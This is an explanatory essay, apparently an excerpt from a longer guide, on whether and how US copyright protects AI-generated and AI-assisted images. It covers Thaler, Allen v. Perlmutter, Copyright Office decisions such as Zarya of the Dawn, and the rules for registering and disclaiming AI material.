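Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony (1884) concerned a printing company that had sold copies of Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde. The Constitution allows Congress to protect the writings of "authors", and the company argued that a photograph has no author because a machine produces it. The Supreme Court defined an author as the person to whom a work owes its origin. Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted. The portrait therefore came from his own conception, with the camera as his tool.

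The Court left open whether a purely mechanical photograph would qualify. Later judges have been generous to photographers, but they still look at what the photographer decided. In Meshwerks v. Toyota (2008), a case about digital models of cars, the Tenth Circuit said that copyright covers a photograph to the extent that it reflects the photographer's choices, such as pose, lighting and background. That ruling binds the federal court in Colorado, where the leading case on prompts is pending.

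Computers raised the same problem by 1965. Abraham Kaminstein, who then ran the Copyright Office, asked whether the computer was merely an assisting instrument or whether a machine had conceived and executed the traditional elements of authorship, such as artistic expression. The Office still uses his wording. Courts have also rejected claims involving other non-human creators. The Ninth Circuit held that copyright does not protect the creations of divine beings and that a monkey cannot sue over its photographs of itself. The Seventh Circuit denied protection to a wildflower garden because its form came from nature.

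The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested the rule on AI when he applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. He stated that a computer algorithm had created the picture autonomously, and he claimed the copyright as the machine's owner. The Copyright Office refused, a trial judge agreed in 2023, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal in March 2025. The appeals court held that a human being must have authored the work "in the first instance", as Dunning, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Thaler v. Perlmutter Further Confirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright Protection*.

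The judges concluded that the Copyright Act requires a human author because several of its provisions make no sense for a machine. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, certain rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and an application must give the author's nationality or domicile. Since the Act was enough to decide the case, the judges did not consider whether the Constitution also requires a human author.

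The appeals court also left open how much a person must contribute when using AI as a tool. Thaler had claimed no human contribution, and by the time he argued that he was the author himself, it was too late for the court to consider it. When he asked the Supreme Court to take the case, a group of professors that included Lawrence Lessig and Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid supported him. IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025) reports that they called the Copyright Office's guidelines on human authorship unworkable. The Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, according to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026). The refusal sets no precedent and leaves the appeals court's ruling in place, so how much a person must contribute remains an open question. That question applies to the rival in version 3, because he would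 name himself, not the software, as the author.

### Why the Copyright Office says prompts are not enough

In its Part 2 report, published two months before the Thaler ruling, the U.S. Copyright Office addressed whether writing prompts makes someone an author. The Office had received more than 10,000 public comments on AI, about half of which dealt with whether outputs can be copyrighted. Most commenters agreed that a simple prompt does not make anyone an author, but they disagreed about detailed prompts.

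The Office reasoned that a prompt conveys only ideas and that the AI system determines how they are expressed. As an example, it prompted Google's Gemini for a professional photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe in stormy weather, and added a long string of terms for lighting, focus and composition. Gemini produced a cat with spectacles and a pipe but left out the highly detailed wood specified in the prompt. It also filled in the cat's breed, colouring, size and pose, which the prompt did not mention, and gave the cat a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

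This experiment used only one prompt and one tool, but it shows clearly enough who made which choices. The second run adds less than it seems to, because a user who fixes the seed can get nearly the same cat every time without gaining any more control over its breed. The Office accepts this, since it wrote that the degree of human control matters, rather than the predictability of the result. Variation between runs is still useful as evidence, because whatever changes while the prompt stays the same cannot have come from the prompt.

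Many tools also rewrite prompts before using them. ChatGPT, for example, turned short requests into longer, more detailed prompts for OpenAI's image model DALL·E 3. The Copyright Office thought this further weakened the user's claim to authorship, because the model works from wording the user did not choose.

Some commenters argued that a user gains control by revising a prompt dozens or hundreds of times. The Office replied that the Supreme Court had already rejected effort as a basis for copyright in Feist. It added that a revised prompt works just as the first one did, so the user is "re-rolling" the dice and getting more pictures to choose from.

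Choosing one of those pictures does not make the user its author either. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, compared it to going to a gallery to look for a painting of an elephant at sunset with trees in the distance. A visitor who finds one that matches the idea exactly still did not paint it.

A prompt that is creative enough can have its own copyright as a piece of writing, separate from any copyright in the image. Its author can then stop others from reprinting the text, but that is of little use against a shop that copies only the picture.

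### The comparison with commissioning an artist

The Office relied heavily on cases about disputes between people who ask for a work and people who make it. In CCNV v. Reid, a non-profit group had an idea for a sculpture of a homeless family and asked an artist to make it. The Supreme Court said that, as a general rule, the author is the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". The Office reads the appeals court's opinion in the same case as holding that detailed suggestions and directions are not enough to make someone an author. The courts left open whether the group was a joint author, but the group had also supplied the sculpture's base, so its claim did not depend on suggestions alone.

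In Sullivan v. Flora (2019), a case closer to a designer's daily work, an illustrator made pictures for a company that sells health products. The company suggested colours, styles and text and sent her rough outlines and sketches. She drew the illustrations with design software, using some of the suggestions and ignoring others. A jury found that the company was not a joint author, and the Seventh Circuit upheld that finding. Most prompts contain less than the company gave her, since they include no sketch.

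A person can be the author of a work without physically making it. In Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce (1991), a man took a set of maps to a printer and directed in detail how to rescale, reletter and combine them. The Third Circuit held that he could be the author because the printer did not change the substance of what he had expressed. The court required the other person's part in making the work to be "rote or mechanical transcription". The U.S. Copyright Office considers it possible that an AI system might one day give users so much control that the system's part would be rote, but it concluded that the systems available in January 2025 did not.

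The comparison has a weakness that favours the prompter. In Sullivan, the illustrator was an author even if the company was not, whereas denying authorship to a prompter leaves the picture with no author. Some of the courts' reasons for being strict with clients also do not apply to software. For instance, courts do not want every editor or art director who makes suggestions to become a co-owner. The Office, however, noted that a client can oversee and understand a human artist's work, and it regarded the user of an AI system as having less control than that. The cases also establish that describing a picture and making it are different acts, and nothing in them suggests that the description becomes authorship when nobody else can be the author.

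### Allen v. Perlmutter

The Colorado artist Jason Allen has asked a court to decide whether writing prompts makes someone an author. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen applied to register it on 21 September that year, named himself as the sole author and did not mention AI. The examiner learned from press coverage that he had used Midjourney and asked him how he had used it.

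Allen replied that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney produced four pictures each time, so he must have had about 2,500 to look at. He used the tool's "variations" feature, which makes four new pictures similar to a chosen one in style and composition, and settled on one he found acceptable. He enlarged it in Midjourney, used Photoshop to improve details and remove flaws, and enlarged it again with another AI program, Gigapixel AI. According to the design magazine BluPrint, Allen estimated that he spent over 110 hours refining the prompt, and said he noted what each word did and where in the prompt it worked best.

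He would not reveal the prompts, which he compared to the secret of a magic trick. He described only their categories: subject, genre, tone, colours, composition, and era or style.

The examiner accepted that Allen's changes to the Midjourney picture included new creative authorship and offered to consider registering them if he disclaimed the rest. Allen refused because he wanted the copyright in the whole picture. McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection* lists three refusals between December 2022 and September 2023, followed by his lawsuit on 26 September 2024. In April 2025 he hired the lawyer who also represented Thaler, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. By August 2025, when he asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, he was also preparing to sell oil-print reproductions of the picture, according to 404 Media's *Creator of Infamous AI Painting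 Tells Court He's a Real Artist*.

Allen's central argument is that copyright requires only slight creativity under Feist, and that he must have met that standard with a picture that won an art competition and that nobody says he copied. He also relies on Sarony, who used a camera and assistants but was still the author because he made the creative decisions. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* adds his complaint that the Office is trying to "police a creator's methods". He says that artists have always kept results they did not intend, and that the same strict test would invalidate many existing registrations.

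In its January 2026 reply, the U.S. Copyright Office argued that Allen had addressed the wrong issue. The Office had found that most of the picture's expression was not his, not that the picture was too ordinary to protect. Feist requires a work to be creative and to originate with its author, so even a beautiful picture fails the second requirement if someone else made it.

The Office supported this with Midjourney's instructions from the period. In them, Midjourney advised users to keep prompts short and simple and to avoid long lists. It warned that the tool would randomise anything the prompt left out, and that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. The Office also submitted sample pictures. A prompt for a "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. A prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears produced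 several with high ears, one with an ear missing and at least one that looked unhappy.

These examples are persuasive about short prompts, but Allen may have written long ones, which is hard to establish because he kept them secret. The Office notes that he never claimed to have specified the number of people in the scene, the colours of their dresses or the position of the light. A ruling against him on this record might therefore have little bearing on a user who discloses a detailed prompt and can show line by line what it produced.

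The Office makes a weaker argument when it says that nothing shows his first 623 prompts affected the 624th. That may be true of the words, but the variations feature carried the style and composition of a chosen picture into the next four, so at least some rounds built on earlier ones. Selecting and building on results does not necessarily help him, because the Seventh Circuit denied copyright in the wildflower garden to the person who planted it, even though he had also selected and tended what grew.

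### How the judge could decide

Allen sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to law. Until 2024, courts often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in Loper Bright v. Raimondo, so Judge William Martínez must decide for himself what authorship means. The Copyright Office replies that the meaning is settled and that it only applied that meaning to one picture, a task on which courts still give agencies considerable leeway.

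The judge could rule for the Office on narrower grounds by relying on the disclaimer. Allen argues that at least some of the picture reflects his creative decisions, but other parts may not, and an applicant must disclaim any part he did not author unless it is trivial. The judge could hold that Allen needed to disclaim something and that his outright refusal justified denying registration, without deciding whether a better prompt could ever make someone an author.

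Allen could also win narrowly. Critics say the Office promises to look at each case individually but in practice rejects everything the AI expressed. If the judge agreed, he could tell the Office to look more closely at what Allen did. The Office argues that a court cannot order it to register the picture and can only send the application back. IP & Media Law Updates points out that even a narrow win would matter to artists, because it could open a way to registration that the current policy seems to close.

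Both sides finished their written arguments early in 2026, and McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) still described the case as undecided on 7 July, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December.

### The case for treating a prompter as an author

Some critics of the U.S. Copyright Office would accept its test but apply it differently. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a person should be the author of an AI image if her prompt is so detailed that the output reflects her own original conception. Christa Laser, another commenter, wrote that detailed prompts already gave users remarkable control over lighting, pose, expression and setting.

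Copyright law gives this view some support, because an idea can become expression as it gains detail. A one-sentence plot is an idea, but courts protect a sufficiently detailed plot even against a writer who uses none of the original words. A prompt can likewise be specific enough to describe one particular composition. Gervais rejected the gallery visitor's claim but allowed for exceptional cases in which a detailed prompt contains creative choices that are directly visible in the picture.

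Edward Lee objects to the test itself. In *Comment of Professor Edward Lee to Artificial Intelligence Study* (2023), he argued to the Office that authorship requires only the minimal creativity described in Feist. He goes further in a later article, *Prompting Progress*, arguing that nothing in the Constitution, the Copyright Act or the Supreme Court's decisions requires an author to control every result, avoid randomness or predict the finished work. Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* reports that Lee filed a brief supporting Allen in September 2025.

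Lee is right that the Act contains no test of prediction, and the Office no longer relies on one. His reading of Feist is harder to accept, because everyone knew which company had compiled the telephone directory, so the Court had no reason to consider how to divide a work between a person who asked for it and the process that made it. If a little creativity in the request were enough, the client in Sullivan would have been at least a joint author, since choosing colours and drawing rough sketches takes some creativity. Even Lee doubts that a prompt of one or two words would qualify.

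### Photographs and chance

Allen's most appealing argument is the comparison with photography. A tourist can press a button on her phone and own the copyright in the photo, even though the phone sets the focus and exposure and somebody else designed the building in the picture. It seems odd that she counts as an author and Allen, who wrote 624 prompts, does not.

A rough calculation shows that the amount left unspecified cannot explain the difference in authorship between prompting and photography. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries about one bit of information per letter, so a 300-letter prompt carries about 300 bits. A 200-kilobyte picture file holds 1.6 million bits, more than 5,000 times as many. But a tourist taking a photograph also supplies few bits when she chooses where to stand and when to press the button, and nearly everything in her picture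 comes from the scene.

The U.S. Copyright Office answers the comparison with photography by saying that a photographer does not own the scene. In Harney v. Sony Pictures (2013), a photographer had photographed a man outside a church with his daughter on his shoulders, and Sony recreated the picture for a television film. The First Circuit held that the copyright did not cover the piggyback pose, the clothes or the church against a bright blue sky. If the same rule applied to prompts, a prompter would have a copyright only in what he decided himself. The rival in version 3 decided only on the subject, so he might establish that prompting is like using a camera and still have no copyright he could enforce.

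Chance raises a related problem. Commenters pointed out to the Office that Jackson Pollock could not control exactly where his paint would land, and that wildlife photographers leave cameras running until an animal walks past. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the place of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own body. The photographer chose the angle, the location and the exposure. In both cases, chance affected part of a work that a person otherwise made. With a text prompt, the model and the random noise supply nearly all the visible form.

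Allen also quotes Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts (1951), a case about engravings based on old paintings. The Second Circuit remarked that an engraver startled by a clap of thunder might make an accidental variation, then adopt it as his own and copyright it. The Office dismisses this as a remark that did not affect the outcome, and notes that the slip came from the engraver's own hand. Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo warn that such "authorship by adoption" would give rights in ideas to people who had no part in giving the work its form. The Office has the stronger argument here, because if adoption were enough, the first person to like a picture could claim copyright in it.

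### Whether the editing tools of 2026 change the answer

The Office based its conclusion on the tools available in January 2025 and promised to keep monitoring them. It accepted that better control over the output might change its conclusion, but said further automation could strengthen it. In the Allen case, the Office noted that newer models from early 2025 offered "some ability to iteratively edit images in plain English", but set them aside because Allen had not used them.

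Some of the evidence in the U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report on copyrightability is out of date. In its example, Gemini left out the wood that the prompt asked for and gave the cat a human hand. An instruction-based editor from late 2026 would probably avoid both errors, but it would still have to choose the cat's breed, because the prompt doesn't specify one. Editors that follow instructions more closely produce images closer to what the user asked for, but they still choose the details the user didn't specify.

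The argument about repeated prompting has weakened more. The Office says that in 2022 Allen could only accept a whole picture or reject it and try again. A user of a 2026 editor can keep a picture and correct it. Suppose the rival takes version 3 and gives 40 instructions. He moves the heron to the right, straightens its neck, adds a second bird behind it, thins the reeds on one side and lowers the sun until it touches the water. Each change starts from the last picture and keeps nearly everything he has already settled. A court would be factually wrong to describe this process as re-rolling dice.

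A user who writes prompts is not necessarily the author of the whole picture. The test in the Andrien case is whether the other party's work was rote, and the answer may differ from one instruction to the next. Tools often follow instructions most closely where the user contributes least. Replacing one blue with another specified by its code, for example, is close to mechanical, but a colour swap contains very little expression to protect. A request for a second bird leaves much more to the tool, which has to draw the bird.

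The user has the best case for authorship when he gives instructions about placement. If he decides where 15 elements go and the tool puts them there, the arrangement is his in much the same way as the combined map was Andrien's. The Office already accepts that a person can own a creative arrangement of AI-generated material, though not the material itself. After 40 edits, the rival's strongest claim would therefore be to the composition, not the feathers, brushwork or light. A competitor who drew his own birds in the same arrangement might infringe, but one who cut out a single generated heron and used it elsewhere probably would not.

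A user who wants to claim authorship should keep every prompt and intermediate image, in order, because the finished file does not show which choices the user made. Allen kept his prompts secret, which would have been an even greater mistake if he had used a tool that could prove his control.

Automation also weakens the user's claim to authorship, as the Office foresaw. The same tools that follow 40 precise instructions can turn six careless words into a finished poster, and most people will use them that way. In the original version 3, for example, the request for a heron among reeds at sunset leaves the stance, the reeds, the palette and the layout to the model, however capable the model is. That request would fail the Office's test, and it falls well short of the detailed prompts that Samuelson, Sprigman and Sag had in mind.

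## What the US Copyright Office registers when a person's drawing or edits remain visible

The rival who made version 3 gave the tool only words, while the designer gave it a drawing for version 4, and her heron is still visible among the snowy reeds. The U.S. Copyright Office recognises three ways someone can hold copyright in work made with AI. An artist can use AI to assist with a work she creates herself, put her own expression into the tool, or modify or arrange the output. How much of the work the copyright covers differs in each case. An applicant who claims more than that may be refused registration altogether, as Jason Allen was when he insisted on registering his whole Midjourney picture.

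### AI as an assistant

Commenters had told the Office that film studios, photographers and musicians already use AI for tasks such as correcting colours, sharpening detail, making actors look younger and removing crowds from backgrounds. Some feared they might lose their copyright by doing so. The Office replied that using AI to enhance human expression does not limit protection, but that it must look more closely when the system makes expressive choices. If the use is purely assistive, copyright covers the whole work, just as it would if the author had not used AI.

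The Office did not rule on the commenters' examples one by one, and removing an object can add AI-generated material. Suppose the designer spills coffee on her poster and has AI remove the stain from a scan. If the stain covered flat blue sky, the software would only have to fill in more blue, but if it covered a dozen reeds, the software would have to invent new ones. Those reeds would be AI-generated material, though a small patch of them would probably be too trivial to matter to the Office.

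One commenter, the company Scenario, proposed a presumption in favour of copyright for outputs from tools that handle several kinds of media and against it for outputs from tools that handle only one. The Office decided that how a person uses a system matters more than what the system is. That approach has held up well, since a single editing program can now correct a colour and draw a second bird in the same session. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) had already applied it to Photoshop. An artist who edits a picture in Photoshop remains its author, but the Office analyses edits made with the program's AI features as it would any other AI output.

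Brainstorming is also an assistive use, provided the artist refers to the AI output without incorporating it. The designer can ask a tool for 30 winter layouts, take the idea of a low horizon from one and draw her own picture. If she traces a heron from one of the layouts, she has incorporated AI output, and the traced outline is not her expression.

### Rose Enigma

An expressive input is a person's own creative material, such as a drawing, that remains perceptible in the output. The Office's main example is *Rose Enigma*, by Kris Kashtanova. Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with roses by hand and uploaded the drawing to an AI tool with a prompt for a young cyborg woman with flowers coming out of her head, in a photorealistic style with cinematic lighting. The tool produced a lifelike, three-dimensional version of the drawing.

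The U.S. Copyright Office compared the two pictures and listed what had carried over: the outline of the mask, the positions of the nose, mouth and cheekbones, the arrangement of the stems and rosebuds, and the shape and placement of four leaves. Kashtanova claimed only the human part and disclaimed "any non-human expression", including the realistic modelling of the nose, lips and rosebuds, the lighting, and the shadows in the background. The Office registered the work on 21 March 2023 with a note limiting the registration to "unaltered human pictorial authorship" that is clearly perceptible in the picture and separable from the excluded material.

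The Office compares this protection to the copyright in a derivative work, which covers only what the later author added. Kashtanova's copyright covers the drawn expression that remains visible, and perhaps how the human and AI elements are combined, but not the AI elements on their own.

In practice, the protection goes further than the disclaimer suggests. Copying the whole finished picture infringes because it also copies the drawing inside it, while borrowing only the lighting or skin texture does not. Cases between these two are difficult because the tool gave volume to a nose that Kashtanova had drawn flat, and the words "unaltered" and "separable" give a court little help in deciding how much of the finished nose is Kashtanova's.

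Some commenters had a broader theory. Columbia University's Kernochan Center argued that a specified starting point limits the "autonomy" of the outputs, so a person who uploads a picture controls the result more than one who types a prompt. On that view, an uploaded drawing might support a claim to some of what the tool added. The Office agreed only in part. It wrote that a person who inputs a copyrightable work is the author of "at least that portion" of the output in which the work is perceptible, and it left open whether the copyright could ever cover more.

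The tool's settings affect the artist's own rights as well as other people's. If a designer runs her poster through image-to-image at low strength, most of her lines survive and her copyright claim is strong. At a strength of 0.8, she may keep only the general layout. If none of her drawing is visible, she is in the same position as someone who only typed a prompt.

### SURYAST

The Office refused to register *SURYAST*, another picture that began with a person's own work. Ankit Sahni, an Indian lawyer, had photographed a building at sunset. He put the photograph into an app called RAGHAV, added Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as the style model, and set a value for how strongly the app should apply the style. The app produced a picture of the sunset in swirling brushstrokes.

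Sahni applied to register the picture and named both himself and the app as authors. The Office refused in 2022, and its Review Board, which hears the final appeal within the Office, upheld the refusal in December 2023. The Board treated the picture as an adaptation of the photograph and found no human authorship in the new material, because Sahni had only chosen two images and a number, and the app had determined how to combine them. The Board said he did not control whether the sunset, clouds and building would appear, where they would go, or what colours they would have.

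Kashtanova's roses passed this test and Sahni's building did not, for reasons that are not obvious at first. Kashtanova had no more control over the tool than Sahni had over the app, and arguably less, because Sahni set the strength of the style. The timing does not explain the difference either, since the Board ruled nine months after the Office registered *Rose Enigma*.

The U.S. Copyright Office later gave its own explanation in a footnote to the Part 2 report, saying that the output in Sahni's case did not clearly show the work he had put in. This explanation has some merit. A line drawing consists largely of contours and positions, and those survived in *Rose Enigma*. Much of what a photographer contributes lies in exposure, light and tone, which a style transfer paints over. The subject remains most recognisable, but a photographer's copyright does not cover the building or the sun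 themselves. However, a photographer also chooses the angle and the framing. The Board accepted that the sunset, clouds and building in the picture came from the photograph, so some of Sahni's framing had probably survived too.

A better explanation is that the two applicants claimed different things. Kashtanova disclaimed everything the tool had added and claimed only what remained visible of the drawing. Sahni claimed the adapted picture, so the Board asked what he had contributed to the adaptation. *Rose Enigma* would also have failed that test, because the tool supplied all the modelling and lighting. If Sahni had claimed only the visible composition of his photograph, he might have got a narrow registration.

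The two outcomes can therefore be reconciled, but the reasoning can be only partly reconciled. Taken literally, the Board's remarks about control would rule out *Rose Enigma*. Neither decision binds a court, but *Rose Enigma* is the safer guide for a designer in this position because the Office chose it as the model example in its 2025 report and put *SURYAST* in a footnote as the contrast.

### Zarya of the Dawn

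Kashtanova wrote the text of the short comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and generated its pictures with Midjourney. Kashtanova registered the book in September 2022 without disclosing the use of AI. The Office then learned from social media posts how Kashtanova had made it and began proceedings to cancel the registration.

Kashtanova's lawyer argued that Midjourney had been only an assisting tool and described a process of trial and error with "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. In February 2023 the Office rejected the claim to the pictures, using the same reasoning about prompts that it later applied to Allen. It accepted the claim to the text and agreed that Kashtanova had been creative in selecting the pictures and placing them with the words on each page. It replaced the original registration with a new one limited to those elements.

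Reprinting whole pages of the book would infringe this copyright, but printing a single picture on a T-shirt without the words probably would not.

Kashtanova had also retouched some of the pictures in Photoshop. The Office found the changes to Zarya's lips in one picture too minor to qualify for copyright. It could not tell from the material it had which parts of another picture, showing an aged face, came from Kashtanova and which came from Midjourney. It wrote that any substantial edits Kashtanova had made to that picture could be human authorship and that the new registration would not exclude them. Kashtanova may therefore hold copyright in part of the picture, but would have to prove which part.

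Under the U.S. Copyright Office's general rule for modifications, a person who changes an AI picture creatively enough owns the copyright in those changes but not in the underlying picture. The changed picture is not strictly a derivative work, because the AI output it builds on is not a work of authorship. The Office still makes the comparison because copyright in a derivative work also covers only the new material. A similar division applies to AI material inside a larger human work. According to the Office, a film with AI-generated backgrounds is copyrightable as a whole even if the backgrounds are not.

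### A Single Piece of American Cheese

The Compendium, the Office's manual of registration practice, states that the Office generally will not register a compilation that arranges only two or three elements. An AI picture with a title and a border is therefore unlikely to qualify, but a comic book easily does. It was less clear whether arranging AI-generated parts within a single picture could qualify.

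In January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office considered whether copyright can protect images that a user edits with an AI tool. In its example, taken from Midjourney's instructions, a user generates a picture of a trail through a meadow, marks an area by hand and asks for a stream there, then does the same in other areas. The Office noted that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let a user control the selection and placement of individual elements. It said that whether the result is creative enough for copyright must be decided case by case.

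The Copyright Office registered such a picture the day after publishing its report. Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the AI image company Invoke, had made *A Single Piece of American Cheese* with his company's software. It shows a woman's fractured face with a third eye, hair like spaghetti and a slice of melting cheese on her head. Keirsey started with a generated image and inpainted it about 35 times, deciding each time whether to keep the result.

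The Office first refused the application for lack of human authorship. Keirsey asked it to reconsider and sent a time-lapse video of the picture being made, and the Office accepted his claim. The registration covers the selection, coordination and arrangement of AI-generated material, but not the eye, the hair or the cheese individually.

This result is in some tension with the Office's view of prompts. The Office holds that choosing one output from several is not a creative act, and each of Keirsey's 35 steps involved such a choice. But Keirsey also decided where each part would go and how it would relate to what was already there, and the finished picture shows those decisions together. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in Feist that a person who creatively selects and arranges facts can own the arrangement, even though the facts themselves have no author.

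The registration has limited weight as a precedent. The Office published a reasoned opinion for *Zarya of the Dawn* but not for this registration, and Keirsey's company had a commercial interest in the result because it sells the software. Nobody has yet had to enforce a copyright of this kind in court. Such a copyright would probably be thin, so it would stop close copies of the whole face but not a new picture with a similar eye. These decisions also do not establish how many parts an artist needs, only that three are too few and that 35 were enough for Keirsey.

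### Disclosing AI material in an application

The procedure for registering works that contain AI material still comes from the March 2023 guidance. Applicants must disclose AI-generated content that is more than *de minimis* (trivial) and exclude it from the claim. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Registration of Works with AI Transcript* records a webinar that June in which officials called this an "appreciable amount" of AI content. They added it to four other categories of material that an applicant cannot claim: previously published material, previously registered material, public domain material and material owned by someone else.

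The requirement is older than AI. In its brief against Allen, the U.S. Copyright Office points out that application forms from as early as 1909 asked applicants to identify the new material in a version of an earlier work. The current Copyright Act lets the Office ask for any information that bears on the existence, ownership or duration of a copyright. The Office argues that the public needs to know what a registration covers, because courts presume that the facts on the certificate are true.

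The law firm Skadden (2023) reported after the webinar that trivial uses of AI need neither a disclosure nor a disclaimer. The guidance does not define the threshold precisely, but it compares trivial AI content to brief quotes and short phrases. One workable test is whether the AI material would qualify for copyright if a person had made it. A snow-covered landscape would qualify, while the removal of a speck of dust would not. In Allen's case, the Office easily found the AI content more than trivial because the Midjourney image made up most of the final picture, though it accepted that closer cases may arise.

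The applicant has to use the Standard Application, the Office's general online form. The cheaper Single Application has no field for excluding AI material. The U.S. Copyright Office gives these instructions for filling in the form:

- In the "Author Created" field, the applicant describes what a human contributed.
- To claim an arrangement, the applicant claims the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the material and states which parts a person created and which parts AI generated.
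- Under "Material Excluded", the applicant briefly describes the AI content and adds the words "generated by artificial intelligence".
- The applicant does not name the AI tool or its maker as an author.
- The "Note to CO" field, which goes to the Copyright Office, has room for a fuller explanation.

An applicant who is unsure what to write can state that the work contains AI-generated material, and the examiner will follow up. Sometimes the examiner will conclude that there is nothing to disclaim. The Office told Allen that it did not want a detailed list of tools or the exact proportion of the picture each produced.

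A good description names things a stranger could find in the picture. "Drawing of a heron and reeds" is better than "artistic direction", which describes an idea or a process and makes a refusal more likely. Disclaiming too much is also risky, because an applicant who excludes "all imagery" may give up the presumption that the drawing is hers.

### Mistakes in an application

An applicant whose claim is still pending can ask the Office's Public Information Office to add a note about the AI content. If the Office has already registered the work, the owner should file a supplementary registration that describes the human contribution and disclaims the rest. The supplementary registration has its own number and date, and the original registration stays in the records beside it. If the owner later sues, the court decides which date applies.

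If the owner leaves the mistake uncorrected, the Office may cancel the registration, as it did with *Zarya of the Dawn*, or add a note that narrows it. A defendant may also challenge the registration in court under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act. The challenge succeeds only if the applicant included information they knew was inaccurate and the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. The law firm Finnegan notes that the court must ask the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, whether the error would have led to a refusal. Finnegan adds that knowingly misstating an important fact in an application is also a crime.

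Honest mistakes do not invalidate a registration. In Unicolors v. H&M (2022), a fabric company had registered 31 designs in one application, though they did not qualify to be registered together. The Supreme Court held that section 411(b) excuses mistakes about the law as well as mistakes about the facts. A designer who had never heard of the disclaimer rule in 2022 could rely on that decision. A studio that registers AI pictures every month in 2026 would have a weaker argument, because the Court also said that deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge.

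An applicant who knowingly fails to disclaim AI-generated material could lose the registration even for the part she made herself. Suppose a designer knowingly claims all of a picture that is half AI-generated. The Office would have registered her half if she had claimed only that. But its position in the Allen case is that it must refuse a claim that the applicant will not limit, so the Register might well tell a court that the full claim would have failed. A federal court in New Mexico reached a comparable result in Oliver v. Meow Wolf (2023), invalidating a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that someone else created.

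### Why registration matters for suing and for damages

The owner of a US work cannot sue for infringement while her application for registration is pending, the Supreme Court held in Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com (2019). The U.S. Copyright Office's *Facts at a Glance* gives a processing time of 2.5 months for the 2025 financial year. An owner who needs a faster decision, for example because a rival is selling prints, can pay extra for one. If the Office refuses registration, the owner may still sue, but she must notify the Register and begins the case without the presumption that the copyright is valid.

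The date of registration also determines what the owner can recover. Under section 412, an owner can claim statutory damages and lawyers' fees only if she registered before the infringement began or, for a published work, within three months of first publication. Suppose the designer first sells the heron poster on 1 March and the rival starts copying it on 10 April. If she registers by the end of May, she can ask for statutory damages without proving any loss. If she waits until September, she has to prove what she lost or what the rival earned. Courts usually treat continued sales of the same copy as one infringement, so suing only over the prints he sells after September would not make her eligible for statutory damages.

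The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal within the Office, is a cheaper route and can award up to $30,000 in total. It accepts claims while a registration application is still pending. If the owner registered too late for section 412, it can still award statutory damages, but only up to $7,500 per work and $15,000 per case. Perlmutter (2026), the Register, told the Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* that the Board had received more than 2,000 claims by May 2026, most of them involving people without a lawyer. She also said that about 30 per cent of respondents opt out, in which case the designer has to go to federal court.

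Registering the drawing therefore matters more than registering the AI version. A rival who copies all of version 4 also copies the heron, so the designer can sue him using the registration for her original poster. She does not need to register every winter, autumn or night-time scene an AI tool makes from it for her.

### How many such works the Office has registered

According to Skadden, the Office said in its June 2023 webinar that it had issued fewer than 100 registrations with disclosed AI use. In January 2025, it spoke of "hundreds". *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (Schliep, 2026) reports that Perlmutter put the figure at more than 6,000 on 21 April 2026. Three weeks later, she told the Senate subcommittee that the Office had registered more than 7,000 claims whose applicants had disclaimed AI material. Both figures are rounded, so the difference between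 them is a poor guide to the monthly rate.

The numbers show that using AI does not by itself prevent registration, but they are small compared with the Office's 415,780 registrations in the 2025 financial year, including 79,712 for visual art. At that pace the Office would have registered about 1.3 million works between March 2023 and May 2026, so works with disclaimed AI material make up roughly 0.5 per cent. The true share of works with AI content is almost certainly higher, because the Office mostly depends on applicants to disclose it. The figures also include books, music and films, and they do not show how many applications the Office refused or how little of each work some registrations cover.

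Perlmutter promised more guidance on disclaimers later in 2026, including a supplement to the March 2023 document. In its Part 2 report, the Office had also announced an update to the Compendium. Neither appears to have come out by early December, so applicants must still work from the 2023 instructions and the few published decisions.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *New Group Registration Option for Two-Dimensional Artwork Now Available* (2026) describes a group application that opened in February. Artists can use it to register between two and twenty published two-dimensional works from the same calendar year for a single fee. It suits a designer with a year's worth of hand-drawn posters, but the Standard Application remains the safer choice for pictures with AI content, since the 2023 guidance requires it. Application fees will rise on 5 January 2027, according to The Authors Guild's *Copyright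 Office Increases Fees in 2027* (2026).

### Records an applicant should keep

The Office asked Allen for his exact prompts, the image as Midjourney produced it and a description of every change he made afterwards, and an examiner may want the same from other applicants. Without records of the edits to Kashtanova's aged face, the Office could not identify them and so could not credit them. Keirsey's video apparently helped persuade the Office to register a work it had first refused.

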